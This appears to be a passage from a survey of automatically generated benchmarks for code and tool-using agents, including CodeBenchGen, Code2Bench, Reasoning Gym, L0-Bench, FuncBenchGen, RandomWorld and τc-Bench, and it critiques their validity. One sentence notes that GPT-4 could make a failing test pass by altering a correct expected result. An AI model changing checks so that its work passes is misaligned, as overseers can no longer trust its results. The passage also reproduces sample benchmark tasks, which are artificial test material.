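It is unclear which of the two rankings is wrong. The generated problems may favour some models, or the hand-made ones may overrate models that saw them in training. HumanEval had been public for almost three years by then, so a generated set that reproduced its ranking perfectly might also have reproduced the effects of contamination. A better comparison would use new hand-made problems that no model could have seen, with the same kinds of task as the generated set.

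### CodeBenchGen and Code2Bench

Two other projects also turn public code into problems, but they get their tests in different ways. *CodeBenchGen* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2024) started with 4,079 Python functions from CodeSearchNet, an older collection of GitHub code. GPT-4 changed each function as little as possible to make it run on its own, for example by replacing calls to outside services with imitations. It then wrote at least three tests for each function, including the expected results.

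These expected results were GPT-4's predictions, so they often disagreed with what the code returned. Only 1,260 of the 4,079 functions passed their tests at first. GPT-4 then tried to debug each failure by changing the solution, the surrounding code or the tests. After three rounds, 2,343 passed. Further checks left 1,931 problems, or 47% of the original functions.

AutoCodeBench avoids this debugging by recording whatever the solution returns, but it also loses the warning that a failed test gives. If a model predicted the result of the faulty booking function without `max` for `[[9, 14], [10, 11]]`, it would probably expect `[[9, 14]]`, and the failed test would expose the mistake. AutoCodeBench would record `[[9, 11]]` as the expected result. The warning only helps if the model then corrects whichever is wrong, the code or the expected result. GPT-4 could also have made the test pass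 by changing a correct expected result.

Xie and colleagues asked graduate students to solve 64 of the problems. The students could search the web but not use AI, and they eventually solved 81.3%. This is good evidence that most of the problems are solvable, but not that the descriptions are complete. The students solved only 34.4% on the first attempt, and some revised their answers as many as 17 times. After each failure they saw the test results, which could have given them information missing from the descriptions.

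GPT-4 wrote this benchmark and also scored highest on it, at 37.2%, compared with 34.0% for the best open model. To reduce any advantage this gave GPT-4, Xie and colleagues had the older GPT-3.5 write additional tests, though they kept the problems GPT-4 had written. The additional tests lowered all the leading models' scores by about the same amount and left the ranking unchanged.

*CODE2BENCH* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) relies less on models. It takes functions from GitHub changes made between May and September 2025, after the training data of all the tested models ended. The original function is the reference answer, so no model rewrites it. A program works out what types of input the function accepts and generates about 500 inputs, a method called property-based testing. An answer passes if it returns the same result as the original for every input.

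AutoCodeBench keeps a function only if its tests achieve full branch coverage, meaning they make every condition in the code come out both true and false. Tests can do this and still miss errors. For `merge_bookings`, the single input `[[9, 11], [10, 12]]` achieves full coverage, because the first booking makes the condition false and the second makes it true. Yet a program with `<` in place of `<=`, or one without `max`, returns the right answer for that input. The 500 varied inputs probably catch far more errors than the coverage rule does.

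Random inputs can also be invalid for a task, such as a booking that ends before it starts. EvalPlus excluded such inputs with hand-written input contracts, but those contracts are hard to write for hundreds of new functions.

The coverage rule also narrows the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues discard functions with branches that the tests can't reach, and real programs contain code for emergencies that ordinary inputs never trigger. They also discard functions that depend on other code in the same project. This leaves 411 Python tasks and 249 Java tasks.

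| | CodeBenchGen | Code2Bench | AutoCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Older GitHub functions, which GPT-4 adapts | Recent GitHub functions, unchanged | GitHub code, which DeepSeek-V3 rewrites |
| Test inputs | Models write them | A program generates about 500 per task | A model writes about 10 per problem |
| Expected results | A model predicts them, then debugs | Running the original function | Running the rewritten solution |
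| Human check | Students solved 81.3% of 64 problems | Experts agreed closely with the filter for trivial functions | Annotators judged 87.6% valid in six languages |
| Size | 1,931 problems, Python | 660 tasks, Python and Java | 3,920 problems, 20 languages |

The human checks measure different things, so the percentages don't show which set is best. In Code2Bench, the experts' close agreement concerns a model's decisions about which functions are worth including, and doesn't show that GPT-4o's descriptions match the tests.

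A benchmark can still include functions that depend on the rest of their project. R2E, described in Jain (2026), *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents*, leaves the original function in its project and tests a model's version against it there. This keeps tasks closer to ordinary programming, where most code relies on other code, but the builders have to get the whole project running first.

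## Reasoning Gym and FuncBenchGen: tasks made by fixed rules

In AutoCodeBench, a language model wrote the problem descriptions, and the most common fault was an incomplete description. In procedural generation, a program creates tasks without a language model. It chooses numbers and structures at random, inserts them into a fixed question template and computes the answer.

A number called a seed determines all the random choices. The same seed always produces the same tasks, so two laboratories can test models on identical sets. Changing the seed takes almost no effort and produces new tasks that a model is very unlikely to have seen. Builders can also adjust the difficulty, for example by changing the length of a program.

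### Running a program before asking about it

Sun, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *L0-Reasoning Bench*, generate short Python programs from a grammar, a set of rules for what a program may contain. In their grammar, a program is a series of statements. Each statement assigns a value, adds an item to a list or removes one, or starts an `if` or `while` block that contains more statements. The generator picks a kind of statement at random, then fills in its parts in the same way. It could produce this program:

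```python
def function(x, items):
    n = 0
    go = n != 2
    while go:
        items.append(x)
        x = x + 3
        n = n + 1
        go = n != 2
```

Suppose the generator draws the inputs `x = 4` and `items = [7]`, and the question is what value `x` has at the end. The generator runs the program, which loops twice and adds 3 each time, and stores the answer, 10. Replacing both 2s with 40 gives a longer task, with the answer 124.

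Some random choices would make the task unusable. If the program raised `n` by 3 each time, `n` would go from 0 to 3 without equalling 2, and the loop would never end. Sun and colleagues add rules that prevent endless loops. They also run each program on its inputs and skip any that cause an error, such as removing an item from an empty list.

### When exact match is enough

A question that asks for the final value of `x` in a given program has only one correct answer. The program has already run before the model sees the question, so the checker only needs to compare two short pieces of text, the model's answer and the recorded value. If the task were instead to write a program that leaves `x` at 10, there would be endless correct answers, and the checker would have to run each program submitted.

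Exact match is sound if only one value is correct, the stored value is right, and the question makes clear how to write it. Running the program ensures that the stored value is right. The written form needs more care, because a model could write the same answer as "10", "10.0" or "x = 10".

NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide to building answer checkers, recommends the simplest rule that accepts every valid answer. Decimal results need a tolerance for rounding, and algebra may need software that recognises `x(x + 1)` and `x^2 + x` as equal. The guide advises builders to extract the final answer from the model's reply before comparing it, and to test the checker on correct answers in other forms and on wrong answers that are nearly correct.

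### Reasoning Gym's two code tasks

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of more than 100 task generators, each with its own checker, for tasks ranging from algebra to games. The library is mainly for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and is rewarded for correct answers, but it can also serve as a benchmark.

Many of the tasks have one correct answer, but open-thought's *Reasoning Gym* page on GitHub lists Rubik's Cube and Countdown as tasks with many. In Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With the numbers 2, 3 and 4 and a target of 14, both `2 + 3 * 4` and `4 * 3 + 2` are correct. Exact match would reject one of them, so the checker has to evaluate the model's expression.

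Only two of the generators concern code. In `bf`, the model must give the output of a program in Brainf*ck, a deliberately minimal programming language. In `codeio`, it gets a Python function and an input and must give the return value. Both test whether a model can follow code, not write it, although Stojanovski and colleagues at one point call the category "code generation".

In *Codeio misleading prompts*, RawthiL, a user of the library, reported a false rejection in the second task. The function adds two musical tones, and the correct result is `[0, 11, 91]`. The prompt asks for the answer as a JSON object, which is a set of named values. A model replied `{"d": 0, "c": 11, "o": 91}`, using the right numbers and the names from the task description, but scored zero because the stored answer was a plain list. A faulty template can spoil every task made from it, but correcting the template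 fixes them all.

The musical function has a realistic purpose and explanatory comments, so it was probably taken from a stored collection rather than generated by a grammar. If so, a new seed changes the input but not necessarily the function, and a model may have seen that function in training.

On the hard settings of all the tasks, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 63.5%, DeepSeek-R1 scored 59.5%, and the best model without special training in reasoning scored 41.5%. These models are now well out of date. From the easy to the hard settings, o3-mini's score fell by 71.9 points on the code tasks, 33.8 on graph problems and 25.6 on algorithms.

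Stojanovski and colleagues take such drops as evidence that the models' abilities are shallow. The drops show that a score on easy tasks is a poor guide to performance on harder ones, but their sizes are hard to compare because the builders chose the difficulty settings. For `bf`, the difficulty goes from 1 to 2, while for spelling words backwards, the longest word goes from 10 letters to 20. There is no common scale on which these steps are equal. The code figure also averages only two kinds of task.

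### L0-Bench and the steps in between

A model can reach the right final value through wrong steps, for example if two mistakes cancel out. Sun and colleagues therefore ask for a trace, which lists each line as it runs and any variable that changes. For the program above, the trace starts with line 2, where `n` becomes 0, and line 3, where `go` becomes true. It has 13 steps and ends with the third visit to line 4, where the loop stops.

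The prompt includes four correct traces of the same program on other inputs to show the required format. The checker passes an answer only if the whole trace matches exactly. A second measure counts the correct steps before the first mistake.

The programs use only addition, subtraction and equality tests, because models struggled with other operations. The benchmark has four groups of 500 tasks, with traces averaging 13, 80, 164 and 246 steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best when it reasoned at length before answering, with 95.1% of its traces fully correct, compared with 6.5% for Llama 3.1 8B.

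Small error rates add up over long traces. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete about 99% of the 13-step traces correctly but only 78% of the 246-step ones. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell similarly, from over 95% on the shortest group of traces to 82% on the longest.

Typical errors include miscopying a list and skipping steps. GPT-4o and o3-mini often left out the last visit to the `while` line, even though the examples included it. A trace with this omission can still have the correct value for every variable. Marking it wrong is fair if the benchmark measures whether a model follows a procedure exactly, but the omission is weak evidence that the model misunderstands the program. These omissions may partly explain why o3-mini scored only 60.6%, below GPT-4o's 76.4%.

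Generated tasks also make controlled experiments easy. Sun and colleagues varied only the number of example traces in the prompt for Llama 3.1 70B. On the longest programs, accuracy rose from 28.0% with two examples to 38.6% with eight, then fell to 23.4% with 32, even though the prompt still fit within the model's length limit.

### FuncBenchGen's hidden graphs

In *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025) generate tool-use tasks with a system called FuncBenchGen. The model receives at least one known value, a set of functions with meaningless names, and the name of a value to find. It must work out which functions to call and in what order. The dependencies between functions form a graph that the model never sees, with an arrow from one function to another if the second can use the first one's result.

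The functions' descriptions give the type and subtype of each value. Here is a small example with simplified type names, in which the known value is 731:

| Function | Needs | Returns | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `func_yep` | The known value | Type B, subtype 1 | 208 |
| `func_kol` | Type B, subtype 1 | Type C, subtype 1 | 455 |
| `func_ayj` | Type B, subtype 1, and type C, subtype 1 | The value to find | 962 |
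| `func_dun` | Type B, subtype 1 | Type C, subtype 2 | 617 |

The model should call `func_yep(731)`, then `func_kol(208)`, then `func_ayj(208, 455)`, and answer 962. It doesn't need `func_dun`, a distractor whose result has the right type but the wrong subtype. If the model passes 617 to `func_ayj` in place of 455, it gets a random wrong number with no error message.

Comparing the final value is enough here. The answer is a three-digit number that the model can't calculate without the functions, so a guess has about a 1 in 900 chance of being right. Extra calls don't count against the model unless it makes more than twice as many as the task requires.

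Builders can set the number of required functions, the number of distractors and the depth, which is the length of the longest chain of arrows (2 in the example). They can also choose whether the distractors accept results from the required functions, as `func_dun` does, or have no connection to them. Maekawa and colleagues first tried linking functions by the names of their variables, but this made the tasks too easy.

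Success fell quickly as the number of required functions grew:

| Model | 5 functions | 10 functions | 20 functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.5% | 14.4% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 2.2% | 0.2% |

Longer tasks have more chances for error, but this doesn't fully explain the decline. If GPT-5 were equally likely to get each required call right in every task, a score of 72.5% with five functions would imply about 53% with ten and 28% with 20. Its actual scores were much lower, so individual steps probably get harder in larger graphs.

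Depth also has a strong effect. On tasks that required ten functions, GPT-5 solved nearly 90% at depth 1, where nine of the functions feed directly into the last one, but fewer than 30% at depths of 4 to 8.

Connected distractors generally hurt performance the most. Unconnected ones seemed to help GPT-5. Maekawa and colleagues suggest that they made it more careful, but the improvement could also be due to chance. GPT-5's 28.9% success rate with ten functions and no distractors comes from only 45 tasks, so its margin of error is about 13 points either way.

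The models rarely called nonexistent functions or passed the wrong number of inputs. For each model, between 67% and 81% of faulty calls needed a value that the model had not yet obtained, as when a model calls `func_ayj` before `func_kol`. In nearly all the rest, the model had already obtained the value but passed a wrong one. Unusually, Gemini 2.5 Flash often seemed to give up, averaging only 1.3 calls in the ten-function tasks it failed.

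Several models did better when each function's reply also repeated all the values obtained so far. GPT-5's success rate on five-function tasks with connected distractors, for example, rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. The repeated values add no new information, so part of the original difficulty was keeping track of them, which the software around a model could do for it.

### Tools made by rule, instructions written by a model

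The functions in FuncBenchGen have no meaning, so a user would never ask for the tasks built from them. *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents* (Sullivan, Hartmann and Koller, 2025) describes RandomWorld, a system that produces more natural tasks, mainly for training. It starts from 73 types of value, such as movie titles, months and prices. Each type comes with a program that produces random examples and another that recognises valid ones.

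To create a tool, RandomWorld picks types for its inputs and outputs. GPT-4o then proposes a name and a description and rates how realistic the tool is. This step discards about 89% of the proposed tools. The tool returns random values of the right type, and the system stores them so the same call always gets the same reply. The values need not make sense together. For example, prices are random numbers from 1 to 5,000, so a pencil may cost more than a laptop.

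RandomWorld next builds a sequence of calls by repeatedly adding a tool that can use a value already available. It removes calls that don't contribute to the final result and adds others until the sequence has the chosen length, from two to eight calls in the experiments. In one example, a tool looks up two items in a shopping cart, another finds the lowest price of each, and a third adds the prices.

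GPT-4o writes the instruction only after this, such as a request for the total cost of the two items. It receives placeholders instead of the tools' results, so the instruction can't reveal them. An agent passes if it returns the right final value, whatever sequence of calls it used.

The instruction may still be too vague, so GPT-4o also attempts each task, and RandomWorld discards any task that GPT-4o fails. GPT-4o gets extra help, including the types of all inputs and outputs, and only the necessary tools in the order of the original solution. About 60% of the tasks remained, and the whole set of 12,000 cost roughly $150 in model use.

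This filter can't distinguish a vague instruction from a clear one that is too hard for GPT-4o. Suppose a generator makes 400 short and 300 long tasks with clear instructions, and 300 tasks with vague ones. If GPT-4o solves 95% of the short tasks, 60% of the long ones and 10% of the vague ones, the filter keeps 590 tasks. The share of vague tasks falls from 30% to about 5%, but the share of long tasks among the clear ones also falls, from 43% to 32%.

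AutoCodeBench's filter removes problems that a weak model always solves, which makes the benchmark harder. RandomWorld's filter has the opposite effect because it removes tasks that GPT-4o fails. The extra help reduces the loss of hard tasks but can't prevent it. Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest letting the agent being trained check new tasks as it improves. Benchmark builders could instead have people review a sample of the discarded tasks to see how many were sound.

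### Can models learn the template?

New tasks protect a benchmark against memorised answers, but not against practice on the same template. Suppose the starting value of `x`, the amount added and the number of passes in the example program can each take 100 values. The generator can then produce a million different questions, but the answer is always the starting value plus the amount times the number of passes. A model that has learned this formula can answer every question without following the loop.

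A richer grammar makes such shortcuts harder to find, but developers can still train on tasks from the same generator. The package page for *Reasoning Gym* lists training projects built on the library, including NVIDIA's ProRL and Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-2. *Reasoning Core* (2026) studies broad collections of rule-made tasks as training data. A high score may therefore mean that a model has practised this kind of task, even if every question is new.

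RandomWorld gives the most direct evidence on whether such practice helps elsewhere. Sullivan and colleagues trained two small models on its tasks, either by imitating correct solutions or by reinforcement learning. They tested the models on new RandomWorld tasks with unfamiliar tools and on two outside benchmarks. ToolQA's questions require tools such as database search, and NESTFUL's maths and coding tasks require calls that use the results of other calls. The NESTFUL column gives the share of tasks with the right final answer.

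| Model and training | RandomWorld | ToolQA, easy | ToolQA, hard | NESTFUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 10.9% | 25.8% | 1.1% | 28% |
| Qwen, imitation | 71.4% | 30.7% | 1.9% | 32% |
| Qwen, reinforcement | 53.6% | 24.3% | 6.3% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 48.3% | 23.6% | 1.5% | 16% |
| Llama, imitation | 85.5% | 8.6% | 1.9% | 4% |
| Llama, reinforcement | 72.1% | 25.1% | 2.3% | 10% |

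Both models improved greatly on RandomWorld but changed much less, and sometimes for the worse, on the other benchmarks. After imitation training, Llama had the highest RandomWorld score but the lowest scores on NESTFUL and the easy ToolQA questions, so choosing a model by its RandomWorld score would have meant choosing the worst one for those tasks.

Sullivan and colleagues' experiment gives little evidence that more generated data would improve scores outside RandomWorld, though they expect further gains from it. After reinforcement learning on a quarter of the training tasks, Qwen scored 34.8% on RandomWorld, compared with 53.6% after training on all of them. With fewer tasks, its score on the easy ToolQA questions was slightly higher (25.0% versus 24.3%), and its NESTFUL score was only one point lower (29% versus 30%).

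The results for Reasoning Gym are somewhat better, though Stojanovski and colleagues tested transfer to outside benchmarks only in maths. Training on the library's maths tasks raised Qwen 2.5 3B's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 48.5% to 58.2%. Llama 3.2 3B gained only 1.1 points on MATH, and both models gained 0.5 points on GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems. These last three gains could be due to chance because they are so small.

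Some skills also carried over between templates in the library. Training on algorithmic tasks raised Qwen's algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9%. But the training also rewarded correct formatting, which may explain part of the gain if the original model had lost marks for badly formatted answers.

A skill could be worth measuring even if it doesn't transfer through training. For a benchmark, it matters more whether models that do well on generated tasks also do well on realistic ones. Maekawa and colleagues defend the realism of FuncBenchGen with the example of a user who asks for a tour near their hotel and a taxi an hour after the tour ends. The agent has to look up the hotel's location before it can search for tours, and pick a tour before it can reserve the taxi for the right time and place. These calls depend on one another like the functions in a graph, but the names "hotel" and "taxi"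 are strong hints about the order, while `func_yep` and `func_kol` offer none. A model that fails the generated task might therefore still manage the trip. Testing the same models on pairs of tasks that share a graph, one with meaningful names and one with meaningless names, would show how much the names matter.

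## τc-Bench: customer-service tasks generated from sequences of tools

RandomWorld picks a series of tool calls first and then has a model write the user's request, but its tools are invented and return random values. TASTE follows the same order with the tools of τ²-bench, which people designed for realistic airline, shop and telecom settings. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to generate τc-Bench, which has 278 tasks and keeps τ²-bench's final-state check.

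τc-Bench starts from sequences of tools to improve coverage. People who write a customer's story first and then work out the tool calls tend to repeat the same sequences. The 50 airline tasks in the corrected version of τ²-bench use only 30 different sequences of tools, which contain 20 different pairs of consecutive tools.

### Sampling an order of tools

TASTE builds each sequence one tool at a time, without any arguments. One of its airline sequences has ten calls:

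1. Look up the customer
2. Look up a reservation
3. Search for one-stop flights
4. Change a reservation's flights
5. List all airports
6. Look up a reservation
7. Look up the customer
8. Change a reservation's baggage
9. Search for direct flights
10. Send a travel certificate

The choice of the fourth call depends only on the second and third, because the sampler is a trigram model, which works with runs of three. It keeps two counts for every tool that could come next. C⁺ is how often the tool has followed those two calls in sequences that a language model accepted as plausible. C⁻ is how often the language model named it as a mistake after those two calls. The sampler turns each count into a share, adding 0.1 so that no share is zero:

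S⁺ = (C⁺ + 0.1) / (sum of C⁺ over all tools + 0.1 × number of tools)

S⁻ comes from C⁻ in the same way. The probability of choosing a tool is then proportional to:

(S⁺ / S⁻^λ)^T

The weight λ controls how much the rejected sequences count, and Keren and colleagues set it to 1. Here is an example with invented counts, only three tools and T = 1:

| Next call | C⁺ | C⁻ | S⁺ | S⁻ | S⁺ / S⁻ | Probability |
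|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the flights | 8 | 1 | 0.786 | 0.133 | 5.93 | 79% |
| Look up the customer | 2 | 1 | 0.204 | 0.133 | 1.54 | 21% |
| Send a certificate | 0 | 6 | 0.010 | 0.735 | 0.01 | 0.2% |

The rejected sequences make the mistake of sending a certificate about five times less likely. Without them, its probability would be 1%. The exponent T starts at 3 and falls towards 1 during training. At 3, changing the flights would have a probability of 98%. The sampler therefore stays close to familiar patterns at first and varies more later.

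In each of 3,000 training attempts, the sampler proposes a sequence of up to 15 calls, and Gemini-3-Flash judges whether a realistic request could lead to it under the company's policy. If the judge accepts the sequence, all its runs of three calls add to C⁺. If not, only the runs that end in a faulty call add to C⁻. The judge accepted 6.7% of airline sequences when the tools were random, 16.7% when the sampler had only the counts from existing tasks, and 86.7% after training. These rates are based on a model's judgments rather than records of what customers do.

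A trigram model also bases each call on only the two before it. If a sequence cancels a reservation and changes it four calls later, only the judge can catch the mistake. Some other generators draw their sequences from a graph of dependencies between tools. *Agent-World* (2026) takes a random walk through such a graph and has a model remove redundant calls. *StateForge* (2026), which produces training data, searches its graph for long chains and averages 69 calls per task. It also requires at least one call that changes something, so an agent can't pass a task by doing nothing.

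### Selecting representative sequences

The trained sampler produces 2,000 different sequences for each company. TASTE groups similar sequences into clusters and keeps the most central one from each, known as the medoid. It uses 50 clusters for the airline and 114 each for the shop and the telecom company, to match the sizes of the τ²-bench sets.

To group the sequences, TASTE needs a measure of how different two of them are. It uses a weighted edit distance, the lowest total cost of turning one sequence into the other. Adding or removing a call costs 1. Replacing a call costs 0.33 if the new tool does a similar job, 0.66 if both tools only read data or both change it, and 1 otherwise. Take these two sequences:

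- look up the customer, look up the reservation, search for direct flights, change the flights
- look up the customer, look up the reservation, search for one-stop flights, change the flights, send a certificate

Replacing one kind of search with the other adds 0.33 to the distance and inserting the certificate adds 1, for a total of 1.33. Keren and colleagues found that clusters mixed requests with different purposes when all edits were weighted equally. The judge checks each medoid again, and if it rejects one, the next closest member of the cluster replaces it.

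### Writing the customer and the records

Gemini-3-Flash then generates a customer whose requests would lead to the ten calls and writes the arguments for each call. In a second step, it writes the database records that the calls need.

The customer in the example is Liam Cohen, a Gold member with two reservations. His flight from San Francisco to New York is delayed, and he wants to move it to 5 June with a stop in Chicago. He then asks for a list of the airline's airports, adds two bags to a flight from Los Angeles to Seattle, asks about direct flights for another trip, and requests a $50 certificate for the delay. The instruction is very explicit and gives Cohen both reservation numbers, the two flight numbers to choose and the card to pay with.

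Of the reference calls, only the three for the new flights, the bags and the certificate change the database. The final-state check does not cover the seven lookups, so an agent could invent the list of airports and still pass.

Some of the requests seem contrived. Cohen asks the agent to recheck his profile because the sequence contains a second customer lookup. In one of the shop tasks, the customer asks for the list of product categories three times, the last time claiming to have closed it by accident. Such requests are likely when tasks are generated from the tools, because the model has to find a reason for whatever sequence it receives. Keren and colleagues want tasks to "reflect common patterns of tool use", but they told the judge to accept uncommon sequences as long as a coherent story could explain them. The method therefore covers more of what the tools can do, but may not cover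 a wider range of real customer requests.

### Testing solvability with masked hints

A program first checks that every call has its arguments, that the records exist and that the reference calls run. A model then looks for conflicts with the policy. Finally, an agent has to complete the task in conversation with the simulated customer.

Like GPT-4o in RandomWorld's filter, this agent gets hints. It could simply copy complete reference calls, so Keren and colleagues shuffle the calls and mask arguments at a rate of 30%. For Cohen's task, the agent might see that it has to change the flights on a particular reservation, but would have to learn from Cohen which flights to book. The task passes if the agent reaches the target state. If a task fails any of the checks, a model tries to repair it using the error message.

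Keren and colleagues evaluated this test on τ²-bench tasks, using the corrections by Cuadron and colleagues to identify invalid tasks. They counted a task as invalid if the corrected version had different reference calls or a substantially rewritten instruction, and excluded tasks with minor fixes.

| | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Valid tasks | 42 | 77 |
| Invalid tasks | 8 | 9 |
| Share of valid tasks that passed (recall) | 75% | 83% |
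| Share of passing tasks that were valid (precision) | 100% | 97% |
| Precision if every task passed | 84% | 90% |

Precision is high, but accepting every task would have scored nearly as well on the shop set, so the results on invalid tasks alone are more informative. The airline figure means that the test rejected all eight invalid tasks, and the shop figure implies that it rejected seven of nine. These results are good, but the samples are very small. A test that accepts a quarter of invalid tasks would still reject eight out of eight about 10% of the time.

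Precision also depends on the share of tasks that are faulty before the test, and newly generated tasks may be faulty more often than τ²-bench's. If half of the tasks that reach the test were faulty, then with the shop's error rates only about 79% of the tasks that pass would be valid.

Too many tasks may also have been labeled valid. Only 8 of the 50 airline tasks were labeled invalid, while Princeton University removed 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench as faulty. The counts aren't directly comparable because the two sets of tasks are different versions. But if some of the 42 tasks labeled valid were faulty, the test's true precision was lower.

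The hints can also hide the lack of a necessary detail in the customer's instruction, because the agent may find that detail among the unmasked arguments. An agent in the real benchmark has no hints, so it would have to guess.

### Making the customer difficult

In the last step, Gemini-3-Pro rewrites each task to make it harder without changing the reference calls. It chooses from a list of tricks that Keren and colleagues wrote, such as having the customer give wrong information, withhold details or demand something the policy forbids. It also adds decoys to the database. The customer may argue for a while but must eventually accept the right answer, so that a careful agent can still succeed.

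The new Liam Cohen tells the agent to find his reservation numbers. He now has two bookings from San Francisco to the New York area, and only one should be changed. He insists on paying with a card that isn't in his profile and claims to be a Platinum member. He also demands $150 for the delay because three people were travelling, but the correct certificate is still $50.

This instruction also leaves out the two flight numbers. If the database contains more than one connection through Chicago that day, an agent could make a booking that satisfies Cohen and still fail. The solvability test runs again on the harder version, but the test's hints might include the flight numbers.

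If the harder version keeps failing the checks, TASTE tries a milder one without decoys, and then falls back on the simple task.

After the evaluation, Keren and colleagues inspected the 15 tasks that no combination of agent and customer had solved, and judged all of them valid. This is much weaker evidence for the validity of the other 263 tasks than for those 15, since agents can pass an ambiguous task by guessing right.

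The set cost $725 in model use, or about $2.60 per task. Sampling and clustering cost about $10 per company, and the rest went on writing, hardening and testing the tasks. This is cheap, but it doesn't include building the environments or writing the existing tasks that TASTE used to start its counts.

### How much more the tasks cover

Keren and colleagues measure coverage with the average edit distance between pairs of sequences and with the type-token ratio, which is the number of distinct runs of consecutive tool calls divided by the total number of runs. The two short sequences above contain seven pairs of consecutive calls. Both start with the same pair, so only six pairs are distinct, and the ratio for pairs is 6/7, or 0.86. The published figure averages the ratios for runs of two to six calls.

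| | Airline, τ²-bench | Airline, τc-Bench | Shop, τ²-bench | Shop, τc-Bench | Telecom, τ²-bench | Telecom, τc-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of calls | 2.84 | 11.36 | 4.82 | 10.66 | 4.53 | 6.50 |
| Average edit distance | 3.76 | 8.42 | 4.89 | 7.07 | 4.32 | 5.50 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Different pairs of tools | 20 | 133 | 65 | 127 | 57 | 279 |

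The largest gains are in the airline tasks, where the edit distance rises by 124% and the type-token ratio by 111%. But the airline sequences are four times as long, and longer sequences have more calls that can differ. Dividing the edit distance by the average length reverses the result, with the airline figure falling from 1.32 to 0.74 per call and the shop and telecom figures falling too. This correction is crude, but it suggests that much of the greater distance comes from length.

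The type-token ratio is better evidence. A larger collection of runs would normally contain more repeats, which lowers the ratio, yet the ratio rose for all three companies. Keren and colleagues also asked GPT-6 Luna to write 100 airline sequences directly and compared them with 100 sequences of the same lengths from the sampler. The sampler's type-token ratio was much higher (0.84 compared with 0.49), but its edit distance was only 5% greater (3.51 compared with 3.34). They didn't check how many of these sequences were plausible.

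Agents can skip lookups and still pass, so the reference calls might include more than the tasks require. To check this, Keren and colleagues took the shortest successful attempt at each task, or the reference calls if no attempt succeeded. The type-token ratio for airline tasks was 0.80, compared with 0.43 for τ²-bench. Agents use a wider range of tools on the new tasks, even though the checker doesn't test what they tell the customer about the lookups.

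### Why the scores fell

Scores dropped in 31 of 33 comparisons between the old and new tasks. The exceptions were DeepSeek-3.1, which stayed at 47% on the shop tasks with one simulated customer, and Qwen-32B, which rose from 28% to 31% on the telecom tasks with a different one. The abstract reports that Gemini-3-Flash's score fell from 82–94% to 28–61%, but the 28% is the chance of passing all three attempts at a task. On single attempts with the same simulated customer, its score fell to 55–61%.

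The airline results also show a large change in the ranking:

| Agent | Gemini-3-Flash as customer, old tasks | Gemini-3-Flash as customer, new tasks | GPT-5.2 as customer, old tasks | GPT-5.2 as customer, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 64% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72% | 34% | 82% | 56% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 58% | 21% | 66% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% | 49% | 58% | 34% |
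| Qwen-32B | 50% | 13% | 36% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 49% | 41% | 48% | 36% |

When Gemini-3-Flash plays the customer, the Gemini-3-Flash agent drops from joint first to fourth of six. With only 50 tasks and no error bars, its 7-point gap with DeepSeek could be due to chance, but its 30-point gap with Claude is very unlikely to be.

Keren and colleagues suggest that the high scores on τ²-bench reflected saturation more than robust ability. Most of the fall in scores probably comes from the deliberate tricks, though broader coverage could also have exposed weaknesses that the old tasks missed. In an experiment with two agents on airline and shop tasks, success rates were 36–55% lower on the hard versions than on the simple ones. If the same range applies to Gemini-3-Flash, which scored 34%, it would have scored between 53% and 76% on the simple airline tasks, compared with 72% on the old ones.

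A smaller experiment on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate apps, points the same way. Keren and colleagues generated 50 tasks from new sequences of calls and then made them harder:

| Agent | Original tasks | New tasks, simple | New tasks, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% | 86% | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.0% | 84% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.2% | 84% | 60% |
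| DeepSeek-3.1 | 41.7% | 84% | 54% |

The new sequences alone made almost no difference for Claude and raised the other agents' scores. Small differences mean little because the original set had only 24 tasks and each agent ran once, but the hardening step lowered every score by at least 24 points. The simple tasks have unusually explicit instructions, which may have offset any extra difficulty from the sequences. Longer tasks do seem harder within τc-Bench, where agents scored 13 to 20 points lower on long tasks than on short ones.

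Difficulty also depends on which model generates the tasks. When GPT-5.2 wrote the hard versions instead of Gemini, success rates fell by only 16–37%, and Keren and colleagues chose Gemini because its tasks were harder. Models often do better on tasks generated by a model from their own family, and Gemini-3-Flash also had to solve each task with hints before it was included in the benchmark. Both effects should have helped the Gemini-3-Flash agent, so they can't easily explain the fall in its success rate.

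The simulated customer is a better explanation for the change in ranking. When GPT-5.2 plays the customer, Gemini-3-Flash stays in first place on the new airline tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) likewise found that τ-bench results depend on which model plays the customer, even when the agent stays the same. The hard tasks probably increase this dependence, because the customer has to follow a complicated script of lies, objections and concessions. If it doesn't concede when it should, a careful agent can fail. Such mistakes can be hard to notice. *UserProxyBench* (2026), which scores simulated customers separately from agents, reports that their most common failure has almost no effect on the agent's score.

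Difficult customers may still be more realistic than the usual simulated ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong. But these results are only a reason to make simulated customers behave more like people, and Keren and colleagues didn't take the customers' tricks from records of real conversations.

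### STAGE-Claw and AutoGym

TASTE reuses an existing environment and checker. Two other recent methods generate both along with the task.

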